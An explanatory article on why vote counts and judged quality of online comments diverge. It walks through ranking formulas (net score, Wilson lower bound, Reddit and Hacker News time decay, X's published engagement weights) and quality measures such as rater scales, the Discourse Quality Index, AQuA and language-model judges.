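# Upvotes and Judged Quality in Online Discussion: Why They Diverge and What It Means for Ranking Systems

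## Upvotes, judged quality and ranking: the basic ideas

Readers of an online discussion can upvote a post or comment to show approval with one click. Many sites also let readers downvote to show disapproval, and use the totals to decide which comments appear at the top of the page. Reddit, a network of discussion forums, works this way, as do Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and the comment sections of some newspapers. These sites use popularity as a guide to merit. People can also assess merit directly, by rating a comment against stated criteria without counting its votes. This rating is the comment's *judged quality*, and it can differ from what the votes suggest.

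The Reddit comments summarised below respond to the question of whether there is huge waste in government spending. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) gave each comment a popularity score and a quality score, both out of 10.

| Comment, in summary | Popularity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: pretends to be amazed that anyone thinks there is more than one government | 8 | 2 |
| Proposes studying real examples to learn what works, then a public and private mix with competition to hold down costs | 5 | 7 |
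| Complains of "low-effort" anti-government spam from "the usual suspect" | 9 | 3 |
| Agrees with another user and calls for more money for the GAO, the US government's auditor, and more teeth against corruption | 4 | 7 |

The popularity figure starts from the *net score*, a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. Twelve upvotes and four downvotes give a net score of 8. Wu and Zhao rescaled the net scores to run from 0 to 10 within each thread, so the sarcastic comment's rescaled score of 8 means that it did well compared with others in its thread, whether its net score was 20 or 2,000. Subtracting downvotes also hides how divided the voters were. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) points out that a comment with 5 upvotes and no downvotes gets the same net score as one with 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes, although the first got only upvotes and the second split voters almost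 evenly.

The total also doesn't show why people voted. One reader may upvote a post because it was funny, another because they agreed with it, and a third because they learned something, but each vote adds one to the total. Some sites try to narrow the reasons. Stack Overflow asks members, in its help page *Why is voting important*, to upvote posts that show research effort and are useful and clear. Codidact, a family of question-and-answer communities, tells members of a religion community not to upvote a post just because it comes from the "right" denomination, probably because some members are tempted to.

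The quality figure came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that Wu and Zhao told to act as an expert. They gave it a *rubric*, a set of written criteria and a scale, based on positive psychology, the study of what helps people flourish. The model scored each comment for its bearing on individual well-being, for constructive use of social media and for character strengths such as kindness and curiosity, then combined the three scores into one number. Wu and Zhao call this standard *normative*, meaning that it concerns how people ought to talk to each other rather than how they do.

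The criteria also reflect one particular standard of quality, which doesn't include whether competition really would hold down costs. Sarcasm will almost certainly score badly on them, but the joke makes the implicit point that a blanket question about "government spending" lumps together many governments that may waste very different amounts. A rater looking for that point might have given more than a 2. Wu and Zhao don't claim to offer a universal definition of good content. They also picked these comments for an experiment on which score people follow when the two conflict, so the table doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

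### Why there has to be an order

The order of comments matters because readers don't read them all. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) uses two months of articles from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. The 5,874 articles drew 1.2 million comments, an average of about 205 each, though half of the discussions had 79 or fewer. The paper cites earlier research showing that on some platforms users view only 3% of the comments, and that most users never change the default sorting. The default therefore largely determines which comments most people see.

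No way of ordering comments is neutral, since even sorting by time favours either the latest commenters or the earliest. *Der Standard* lets readers sort by newest, oldest, most upvotes or most downvotes, and its staff and volunteers pin a few comments above the rest. Comments that a publication selects in this way are called *editors' picks*. Reddit puts the highest-scoring comments first by default, as *What Is Reddit?* explains, but users can switch to the newest or to "controversial", which raises posts with many upvotes and many downvotes.

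A *ranking system* is any procedure that decides the order in which items appear. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes such systems as ranging from simple popularity counts to models that predict what an individual will do next. A *recommender system* also selects which items each user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps. The system narrows an enormous stock of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, scores each one, typically by predicting how the user will react to it, and shows those with the highest scores.

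Those predictions are based mostly on *engagement signals*, which are recorded reactions such as votes, likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent reading. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that occurs in ordinary use of a platform and is thought to correlate with value to somebody. The correlation is weaker for some signals than for others. An upvote is at least deliberate, whereas a click may mean only that the user wanted to see what the item was. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people also reply because they are angry, and that Twitter users pressed "favorite" to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

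A site that ranks by these signals is pursuing a *proxy objective*, a quantity it can measure in place of the value it wants to serve. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) describes engagement as "only a crude proxy" for what users get out of a recommendation. Platforms rarely have data on that benefit, since they can learn about it only by asking. Much of the proxy's appeal is that votes and clicks arrive by the million at no extra cost.

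Facebook has surveyed users on whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube surveys viewers about their satisfaction with past recommendations. The answers are *stated preferences*, meaning what people say they want, as opposed to what they click on. But surveys reach a tiny fraction of users, and a stated preference is not a judgement of quality. For example, a reader may sincerely say he comes to Reddit for the jokes without thinking the jokes are high-quality comments.

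How far to trust any of these measures depends on its reliability and validity. A measure is *reliable* if the same comment would get the same score on another day or from another rater. It is *valid* if it captures what its makers set out to measure. Milli and colleagues use the example of a reading test. Examiners assume that high scorers read critically, but if pupils can do as well by always picking the longest answer, the test is measuring something else, even if its scores are consistent.

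Ratings of comments can also be reliable without being correct. GPT-4o might give the sarcastic reply a 2 every time, which would show that its rating is reliable but not whether 2 is right. Anyone who recounts a comment's votes gets the same total, but that total might have been different if the thread had run again with different people arriving first.

A common way to validate a new measure is to compare it with an accepted measure of the same thing. Böwing and Gildersleve observe that no universal metric of comment quality exists, so comment measures lack that starting point. When a vote total and a rating disagree, we therefore cannot tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong.

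### How a vote count and merit come apart

A comment's vote count can differ from its quality for three reasons: comments get unequal exposure, voters reward things other than quality, and authors adapt to the votes. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

Unequal exposure is mostly arithmetic. The upvotes a comment can expect are roughly

upvotes = number of readers who see it × share of those readers who upvote it.

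Suppose two comments each get an upvote from one in ten of the people who see them. If 1,000 people see the first and 100 see the second, the totals will be about 100 and 10, making the first comment look ten times as good. Early comments routinely get this advantage. They are more visible, and so more likely to collect upvotes whatever their quality, as *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) says of mental health support forums. This distortion is called *exposure bias*.

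Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, uses the same idea to define an article's quality as the relative number of votes it would have received if an equal number of users had seen each article in a bias-free way. In the formula above, that means holding the number of readers equal and comparing the shares who upvote. "Bias-free" also has to exclude *herding*, the effect of votes already on display on later votes. Under this definition, voters are the right judges of quality, but the conditions under which they vote can distort the vote counts.

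Even if every comment got equal exposure, vote counts would show how many people liked each one, which is different from its merit. Wu and Zhao suggest that the reasoned comment on government waste did only moderately well because its language was dense and less engaging, and that the sarcastic one gained from its playful style. This is a guess, but if it is right, showing both comments to the same thousand people would not help the reasoned one much. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues more broadly that behavioural signals, especially when there are very many of them, over-represent fast and emotional responses at the expense of reflective ones. Loyalty also makes votes a worse measure of merit, as in Codidact's example of the right denomination.

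Authors also adapt to votes, which changes what gets posted. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* treats a post's votes as a reward or punishment for its author. Some sites add further rewards. On Stack Overflow, for example, upvotes add to an author's reputation, which unlocks privileges on the site. Drawing on earlier studies, Böwing and Gildersleve describe a social pressure to write for upvotes instead of for quality. They add that disapproving responses can drive away even civil commenters. Writing for upvotes follows the same pattern as teaching to the test in schools, which economists and computer scientists often call *Goodhart's law*. Once people know that a measure decides something important, they work towards the measure, and it stops meaning what it used to.

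Adaptation changes which comments get written, which is different from a measurement error. Exposure bias leaves a good comment on the page with too few votes, and a better counting method could in principle find it. But if the author of the reasoned comment concludes that jokes do better and writes a joke next time, there is no second reasoned comment to find. The later discussion would be worse even if every vote fairly recorded what readers thought of the available comments. Adaptation can also improve discussion, because where voters reward research effort and clarity, an author who wants votes has a reason to do the research.

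### Two views of what a vote is worth

On one view, an upvote is a judgement, and adding up many upvotes pools knowledge that no editor has. The readers of a comment about government waste may include a retired auditor and someone who saw its claim refuted last week. Many studies therefore use this "wisdom of the crowds" as the standard for testing other measures.

Another argument for this view is political: votes are legitimate because readers cast them. Reddit (2023) made that argument to the US Supreme Court in a brief against Texas and Florida laws restricting how platforms moderate content. The company said that because its users vote on what should rise in prominence, humans and not centralised algorithms mainly drive what appears. The brief also gives a good reason to distrust any single rubric, since Reddit has more than 100,000 active communities, most with their own rules. One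 *Star Trek* forum requires its members to be nice, while another requires them to explain the reasoning behind their posts.

The brief is less consistent about what a vote means. It says in one place that users vote on content according to their "perception of its quality", and in another that they vote on content they "embrace or reject". This difference matters a great deal for a ranking, though hardly at all for a free-speech argument, since both are expression. The people who vote also need not resemble the whole readership. Anyone can read the comments at *Der Standard*, but only registered users can vote. Among the paper's online readers about 45% are women, compared with 20% of its active commenters.

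The opposing view is that votes record readers' reactions, and that judging quality requires criteria. *HotComment* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for comment popularity, interprets earlier research as showing that constructiveness, sound reasoning and usefulness to the conversation do not always coincide with likes or replies, so researchers should often model them separately. Milli and colleagues likewise argue that designers must face the question of what they value before they can measure it. Written criteria have one clear advantage over clicks, which is that people can read them, object to them and propose better ones.

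But rubrics set different standards depending on who writes them. Wu and Zhao's rubric rewards kindness, while the human raters in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) scored whether a comment adds to the conversation, which a rude but well-informed comment might do. Böwing and Gildersleve warn that outside assessors can bring in their own biases, and that editors' picks may reflect undisclosed policies. Even an accurate rubric would not be enough. Stray and colleagues argue that the people a measure affects must be able to accept the process as legitimate. Votes start with an advantage over a language model's scores in this respect.

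The two camps are closer than they look. Milli and colleagues grant that engagement carries some signal of value, and the *Star Trek* forum that demands reasons has written criteria on a site run by votes. But the camps would still disagree if everyone in the government-waste thread saw all four comments at once, with the scores hidden, and the sarcastic one still got more votes than the reasoned one. By Stoddard's definition, extended from articles to comments, the sarcastic comment would be better. A defender of criteria would answer that the votes show only that readers enjoyed it more. The two answers are nearly the same in a forum for jokes, but not in one where someone has asked which medicines are safe to take together.

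## How sites turn votes into an order

A site that sorts comments by votes has to reduce each comment's upvotes and downvotes to a single number. The simplest method is to subtract downvotes from upvotes and put the comment with the highest score first.

Net scores grow with the number of voters, so a less-liked item can rank higher. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) compares an item with 600 positive and 400 negative ratings to one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative. The second has the higher net score, 1,000 to 200, although only 55% of its voters liked it, compared with 60% for the first. A comment that slightly more than half of voters like will tend to keep rising as long as people vote on it.

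A site can remove the effect of audience size by sorting on the share of upvotes instead:

share = upvotes ÷ (upvotes + downvotes)

Ranking by the share of votes that are upvotes works well once every comment has plenty of votes, but badly before then. An item with two upvotes and no downvotes has a share of 100%, so it ranks above an item with 100 upvotes and one downvote, which has 99%, even though most people would expect the second item to be better. When Miller wrote, Amazon was making this mistake, and Urban Dictionary was making a different one by ranking on upvotes minus downvotes.

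### Correcting for small samples

Miller's remedy is to rank each comment by the lowest share of upvotes it could plausibly deserve, given the votes so far. The method treats those votes as a random sample of the votes a much larger group of readers would cast. Two votes are weak evidence about the larger group, while 101 are fairly strong evidence.

A *confidence interval* turns this idea into a range. Suppose the true share is p and n people vote. The share we observe, p̂, will differ from p by chance, typically by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. About 95% of the time, the gap will be smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson interval, which EFavDB's *Ranking revisited* credits to E. B. Wilson in 1927, contains every value of p that would put the observed share within that distance. Solving a quadratic equation gives its lower end:

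lower bound = [p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For nine upvotes out of ten votes, p̂ is 0.9 and n is 10. The part in square brackets comes to 0.9 + 0.192 − 0.267 = 0.825, and dividing by 1.384 gives 0.60. A comment that only 60% of readers would upvote could still, with some luck, get nine upvotes from its first ten voters. The calculation fits in a single database query, like the one laguiar posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

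The table compares the three methods, with the highest Wilson bound first.

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score | Share of upvotes | Wilson lower bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 0.95 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 90% | 0.83 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 80% | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 600 | 400 | 200 | 60% | 0.57 |
| 5,500 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 55% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0.34 |

The Wilson bound ranks nine upvotes out of ten below 80 out of 100, even though nine out of ten is a larger share, because luck can affect the share more when there are only ten votes. Ninety out of 100 is the same share as nine out of ten, but its bound is higher, at 0.83. The bound also orders both of Miller's problem cases correctly. Reddit adopted this method in 2009 for a comment sort called "best".

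The method gives new comments low scores. If all n votes so far are upvotes, the formula simplifies to n ÷ (n + 3.84), so a comment with a single upvote scores 0.21. A comment with 50 upvotes and 50 downvotes scores 0.40 and ranks above it. In a long thread, it may take a long time for enough readers to find the new comment and vote on it.

*Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) offers a more flexible alternative. Bayesian methods start from an assumption about what a typical item is like, which counts for less as votes accumulate. A simple version gives every comment five imaginary upvotes and five imaginary downvotes. The comment with one real upvote then has 6 out of 11, or 0.55, and beats the evenly split comment at 0.50. Nine out of ten becomes 0.70 and 80 out of 100 becomes 0.77, the same order as under the Wilson bound. A site that wants to give new comments more of a chance can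 change the imaginary votes. Using either approach probably matters more than which one a site chooses. A participant in the forum discussion *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* calls both far better than the naive methods.

Both corrections make a ranking more reliable, because a handful of votes is less likely to decide the order, but they don't make it more valid. Suppose 90 out of 100 voters upvote a joke and 80 out of 100 upvote a careful answer. The lower bounds are 0.83 and 0.71. With a hundred times as many votes in the same proportions, they would be 0.89 and 0.79. The extra votes would make us more certain that voters like the joke more, but not that it is the better comment.

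The corrections also depend on the votes being roughly a random sample, which they often aren't, because a comment's position and existing score affect who votes and how. The formula leaves out readers who don't vote, so nine upvotes and one downvote give 0.60 whether 12 people read the comment or 12,000. *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* also suggests using users' scrolling to estimate how many people read each item, and counting upvotes per reader.

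On a site with likes and no downvotes, the Wilson bound doesn't help, because sorting by it would give the same order as sorting by likes. Every comment has a positive share of 100%, so the bound is n ÷ (n + 3.84), which rises with the number of likes, n.

### Letting posts age

A comment thread can keep roughly the same order for weeks without much harm. A front page can't, because regular visitors want to see something new. Sites therefore combine votes with age, and Reddit's "hot" formula for posts is a well-known example:

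hot = sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + t/45,000

In this formula, s is the post's net score and t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed date in 2005. The sign is +1 for a positive net score, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The formula uses the larger of |s| and 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The logarithm goes up by one each time the net score grows tenfold, and the time term goes up by one every 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours). A tenfold higher score therefore makes up for 12.5 hours of age. A post with a net score of 1,000 ties with one that has 100 and went up 12.5 hours later, and with one that has 10 and went up 25 hours later. Doubling the score makes up for about 3.8 hours, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

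Early votes therefore count for much more than later ones. Raising a post's score from 1 to 10 lifts it as much as raising it from 10 to 100, so nine early upvotes have the same effect as the next 90. The formula also has the weakness that Miller found in net scores, though the logarithm reduces it. His item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings could be almost nine hours older than the better-liked item and still rank equally.

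Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, divides a story's points by a power of its age. The best-known version is:

rank score = (points − 1) ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Subtracting one point removes the submitter's own vote. Adding two hours to each story's age prevents new stories from getting enormous scores when their age is close to zero.

In Reddit's formula, a post's time term never changes after posting, so two posts can swap places only if someone votes. On Hacker News, two stories can swap without any votes. For example, a 2-hour-old story with 11 points scores 0.82, ahead of a 20-hour-old story with 101 points, which scores 0.38. A day later, with no more votes, the older story leads by 0.10 to 0.02, because the 18-hour age gap matters less now that both stories are old.

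Both formulas, in these exact forms, come from old code. Reddit made its code public in 2008 and stopped updating the public copy in 2017, so the site may now sort posts quite differently. The 1.8 comes from an old release of the Hacker News code. Hacker News still says it divides points by a power of age, but it also lists other influences on rank, including user flags, moderator decisions and software that demotes overheated discussions. These influences make a story's place on the front page a poor guide even to its popularity.

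### Ranking by predicted reactions

Everyone who chooses one of these sorts gets essentially the same order. Large social networks usually give each user a different one, by a method known as *learned ranking*. A machine-learning model trains on records of what users did in the past. For each user and each post, it then predicts the probability that the user will like the post, reply to it, share it and so on. The site multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

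score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The weights can determine which post ranks higher. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a model makes the following predictions for one user and two posts.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

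Post A ranks above post B when a reply counts the same as a like, and below it when a reply counts ten times as much. The two tie when a reply counts three times as much. The model's predictions are the same in all three cases, and the company could not determine which weight to use by improving them. It could test which weight brings users back most often, but it would first have to decide that bringing users back is its goal.

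Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* explains that Facebook's models help select the comments each user is most likely to engage with. The models also estimate how likely a comment is to be spam or abuse that Facebook should demote, based partly on how likely viewers are to hide or report it.

The method fixes one weakness of raw totals. An old post with 5,000 likes has no automatic advantage over a new post with five, because the score depends on what this user will probably do next. But the model is still trained on people's reactions to posts that earlier rankings had selected for them.

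### What X's published code shows

X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed an unusual amount about how it ranks posts. In 2023 it released the scoring formula for its default "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists revised weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change such weights often.

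X later replaced that system. The code that X (2026) published in January and updated in May uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the AI model Grok. The score was still a weighted sum of probabilities, but the code left out the values of the weights. The scoring function, as reproduced in skills.sh's *x-algo-scoring*, multiplies the probability of a like by a constant named FAVORITE_WEIGHT but doesn't show its value. Researchers told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that the January release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works.

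X released the weights on August 13, 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the new code includes "the parameters used to weight different signals". Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives these values, among others:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
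| Reply, quote, or send in a direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

A reply has ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the last column of the example above. With X's numbers, post A would score 0.10 and post B 0.17, so B would rank above A.

These weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have done it. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a Business Insider analysis that instead presents them as points a post earns each time somebody acts, with a copied link worth 40 times as much as a like. On the same reading, one report would cancel out 468 likes. That claim spread so quickly that X's developers added an explanation to the code the next day.

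The difference is large because some actions are very rare. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At typical probabilities, the report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the like term adds, even though its weight is 468 times as large. The report term matters most when the model predicts an unusually high chance of a report. If it predicted even a 3 in 10,000 chance that the user would report post B, and no chance for post A, B would lose its whole lead.

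For the same reason, the weights don't directly show how much X values each action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, points out that the weights partly make up for how often each action happens. Likes are common, so they need little amplification. We can't tell from the table whether a high weight on copying a link reflects a belief that people pass on posts they find valuable or just the fact that few people copy links.

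Ranking also involves steps beyond the weighted sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a system that gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account doesn't fill the feed. Another step spreads out similar posts.

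One of the adjustments raises the weight on a predicted reply to an original post from 5 to 20 when two users follow each other, which favours posts likely to start a conversation between them. Another can lift one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. This second adjustment partly addresses the problem that new comments face under the Wilson bound, since a post that nobody sees can't collect reactions.

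The actions in Antipov's account of the scoring formula are all things a user might do with a post, and none is a judgement of whether the post is accurate or well argued. A predicted reply adds the same amount whether the user is likely to thank the author or insult them, unless the model also predicts a block, a mute or a report. X checks posts for spam, abuse and other problems mainly through separate filters, which can keep a post out of recommendations whatever its score.

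The August release lets outsiders examine the formula and run parts of the system without X's internal infrastructure, using synthetic data and smaller configurations that X supplied. These don't reveal the probabilities that the live system assigns to real users, so outsiders can't work out which signals contribute most to a typical feed. They also have no direct way to confirm that X's servers run the published code.

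## How comment quality is judged without counting votes

Judging whether a comment is accurate or well argued requires reading it and applying a standard. Paid raters, newspaper editors, academic coders or a language model can do this.

### Raters with a scale

In 2016 Facebook needed quality scores for comments so that it could compare two ways of ordering them. George Berry of Cornell and Sean Taylor of Facebook describe the procedure in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*. They sampled 100,000 comments from the 5,000 largest English-language Facebook pages. A team of 23 professional raters scored them in the context of the original posts, using this scale:

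| Rating | Kind of comment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Spam, irrelevant, out of context or aggressive |
| 2 | Perhaps relevant, but doesn't move the conversation on |
| 3 | Keeps the conversation going with an original remark, question or opinion |
| 4 | Offers several ideas, useful new information or a new perspective |
| 5 | Makes an in-depth and interesting point that adds something exceptional |

Berry and Taylor call this a "know it when you see it" approach. They didn't know which features make a comment good, so they relied on the raters' intuition rather than a list of them. This leaves some ambiguity, since an angry comment with new information fits the descriptions of both a 1 and a 4.

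Two raters scored each comment. To check their consistency, Berry and Taylor used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the raters' disagreement with what chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters systematically disagree. Correcting for chance matters because raw agreement can be high just because one answer is very common. If two raters each call a random 90% of comments low quality without reading them, they will agree on about 82% of comments, but alpha will be close to 0. On a graded scale, researchers can also weight disagreements by size, so that ratings of 2 and 3 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

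Facebook's raters reached an alpha of 0.714, which means they disagreed about 29% as much as they would have by chance. Berry and Taylor call this alpha "fair", and it is just above 0.67, a common minimum. Alpha measures reliability, not validity.

Berry and Taylor then kept only the comments on which both raters agreed, and called anything rated 3 or higher "high quality". 34.6% of comments qualified. Reducing the ratings to two categories lost little information, because ratings of 1, 4 and 5 were rare, but the threshold was low enough that a passable question and an outstanding short essay both count as high quality.

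The last step was to train a classifier to predict the label from a comment's text, so that Facebook could score comments nobody had rated. Given one high-quality and one low-quality comment, the classifier scored the better one higher 90% of the time. That figure probably overstates the classifier's accuracy, since dropping the disputed comments removed the hardest cases. The classifier also averaged the numbers representing each word, which discards word order, so "the auditors cheated the contractors" and "the contractors cheated the auditors" would get the same score.

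Editors can pick comments without rating them on a scale. Their picks are examples of what a publication values, but they provide little information about the remaining comments, many of which the editors may never have read.

### Scoring the parts of a contribution

Researchers who study *deliberation*, the reasoned discussion of public questions, usually break quality into parts. Their best-known tool is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues designed in 2003 for parliamentary debates. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, adapted it for online chat as follows:

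| Criterion | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others said | Responds to it |
| Level of justification | Gives no reason | Gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good |
| Respect for affected groups | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for others' proposals | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
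| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | Holds to a position | Seeks common ground on the policy |

The level of justification runs from 0 to 3. In the thread about government waste, "give the auditor more money" would score 0. Adding "there's waste everywhere" might raise the score to 1, because the commenter gives a reason but doesn't connect it to the proposal. "More auditors would catch overcharging before the government pays" makes that connection and scores 2, and a second complete reason raises the score to 3. The coder doesn't check whether the reasons are true.

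*From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) points out further limits of the original index. It has no standard rule for combining its categories into one score, leaves out clarifying questions, and counts interruptions only if a participant complains about them.

*AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score that combines several features of a comment into one measure of quality. Trained coders scored German comments from 0 to 3 on features such as relevance, justification and sarcasm, and the researchers trained 20 small models to predict those scores. Separately, nine crowd workers per comment judged whether it enriched the discussion. Each feature's weight is the correlation between the coders' scores for it and the crowd's judgments. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.) AQuA multiplies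 each predicted score by its feature's weight, adds the results and rescales the total to run from 0 to 5.

The published weights show how much a feature changes the final score when it goes from clearly absent to clearly present:

| Feature | Weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.40 | +0.89 |
| Justifies a statement | 0.29 | +0.65 |
| Refers to another user's personal characteristics | 0.21 | +0.48 |
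| Insults someone | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Asks a genuine question | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| States an opinion | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| Uses sarcasm | −0.15 | −0.34 |

A genuine question therefore lowers a comment's score slightly more than an insult does. When Behrendt and colleagues scored the transcripts of a European citizens' discussion, the three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions, including one about how large the problem of worker migration was becoming. Such questions may add little on their own, but a discussion would probably be worse without them.

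Some of the weights also rest on very little data. The researchers were surprised that references to personal characteristics received such a favorable weight, but coders found that feature in only one of the 178 comments used to set the weights. The weight for sarcasm, which carries AQuA's largest penalty, rests on more data because sarcasm was fairly common. But the model that detects sarcasm was among the weakest of the 20, so AQuA will often apply that penalty to the wrong comments.

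*Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) adds the AQuA score to adhocracy+, a public participation platform, where software highlights comments that score above a threshold. This is close to an automated editors' pick, but users can look up the criteria.

A high score may show only that a contribution has the form of good discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) applied AQuA to discussions among language models and reported an average score of 2.94, compared with 2.98 for people in the European discussion. Language models easily produce polite, justified proposals, whether or not anyone in the discussion is considering them.

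### Classifiers and language-model judges

A classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, then estimates the probability that a new comment fits a given label. The most widely used has been Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity and shuts down at the end of 2026. Toxicity is only a small part of quality, since a civil comment can still add nothing to the discussion.

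A language model can apply a whole rubric without training on labelled comments. Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemma model the seven criteria above, the discussion so far and one message to judge. The model returned a score and a one-sentence reason for each criterion. They ran it three times per message and combined the results.

For single messages, Gemma's total scores correlated at 0.88 between runs, at 0.77 with another Google model's scores, and at 0.70 with the consensus of three human raters. In the human comparison, which used 89 messages, agreement was highest on level of justification (0.74) and lower on respect for counterarguments (0.49) and respect for affected groups (0.05).

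Gemma and the human raters gave identical scores on 73% of messages, despite the correlation of 0.05. Most messages probably say nothing positive or negative about the affected groups and get the neutral score, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026) reports 0.89 on the same criterion using AC1, a statistic that stays high when most items get the same score. We can't learn much from either figure about whether models can spot the rare disrespectful comment.

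Liu compared four models with two trained coders on 200 speeches from the British House of Commons:

| Criterion | Agreement between the two coders | Agreement between the models and the lead coder |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The models agreed with a human rater nearly as well as a second person did, including on counterarguments, where agreement was low even between people. Liu blames the rubric's wording for the low agreement, which seems right, because using a better model wouldn't make an unclear question clearer.

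Longer texts are harder to score. Shizgal and colleagues had six models score Israeli parliamentary committee meetings in segments of up to 1,500 words. On the original index, the models' alpha averaged 0.40, and it was 0.08 for the level of justification. A segment of that length contains many speakers, so it may not have a single level of justification.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human raters on answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreement between models and people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement among people. On a criterion with checkable requirements, it was 88%. The numbers may differ for discussion comments, but most rubrics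 for them are closer to the subjective criteria.

Some of the errors are linked to the word "you". Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on news comments that most crowd raters had called non-toxic. Haiku flagged 12% of the comments without "you" as toxic, and 51% of those that used it four or more times. The corresponding rates for a single crowd rater were 6% and 10%. One comment that Haiku flagged was a friendly recommendation to read an "awesome article".

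People say "you" more when they reply to each other, so this error makes long exchanges look hostile. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply depth by Haiku's labels, but it fell by 0.12 points by the crowd's labels. Overall agreement scores didn't reveal the problem. A version of Haiku that rated toxicity from 0 to 100 agreed with the crowd better than Gemma did. But it still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma correctly showed it falling.

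Length can mislead models too. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models tended to prefer padded chatbot answers to the originals, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All four could usually tell when an answer was missing something. A site that used one of the first three to score comments might reward people for writing more words.

### How noise hides agreement

Random errors in votes and ratings make the two look less related than they are. We can think of each score as a stable part, which the comment would get every time, plus random error. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variation in scores. If the errors in votes have nothing to do with the errors in ratings, they add variation to both measures but no agreement between them. The correlation then shrinks by a predictable amount:

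observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between votes and quality is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.7 for the votes and 0.8 for the ratings, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.45. Even if votes and ratings measured exactly the same thing, their correlation would be only about 0.75. A researcher who found 0.45 and knew both reliabilities could divide by 0.75 to recover the 0.6.

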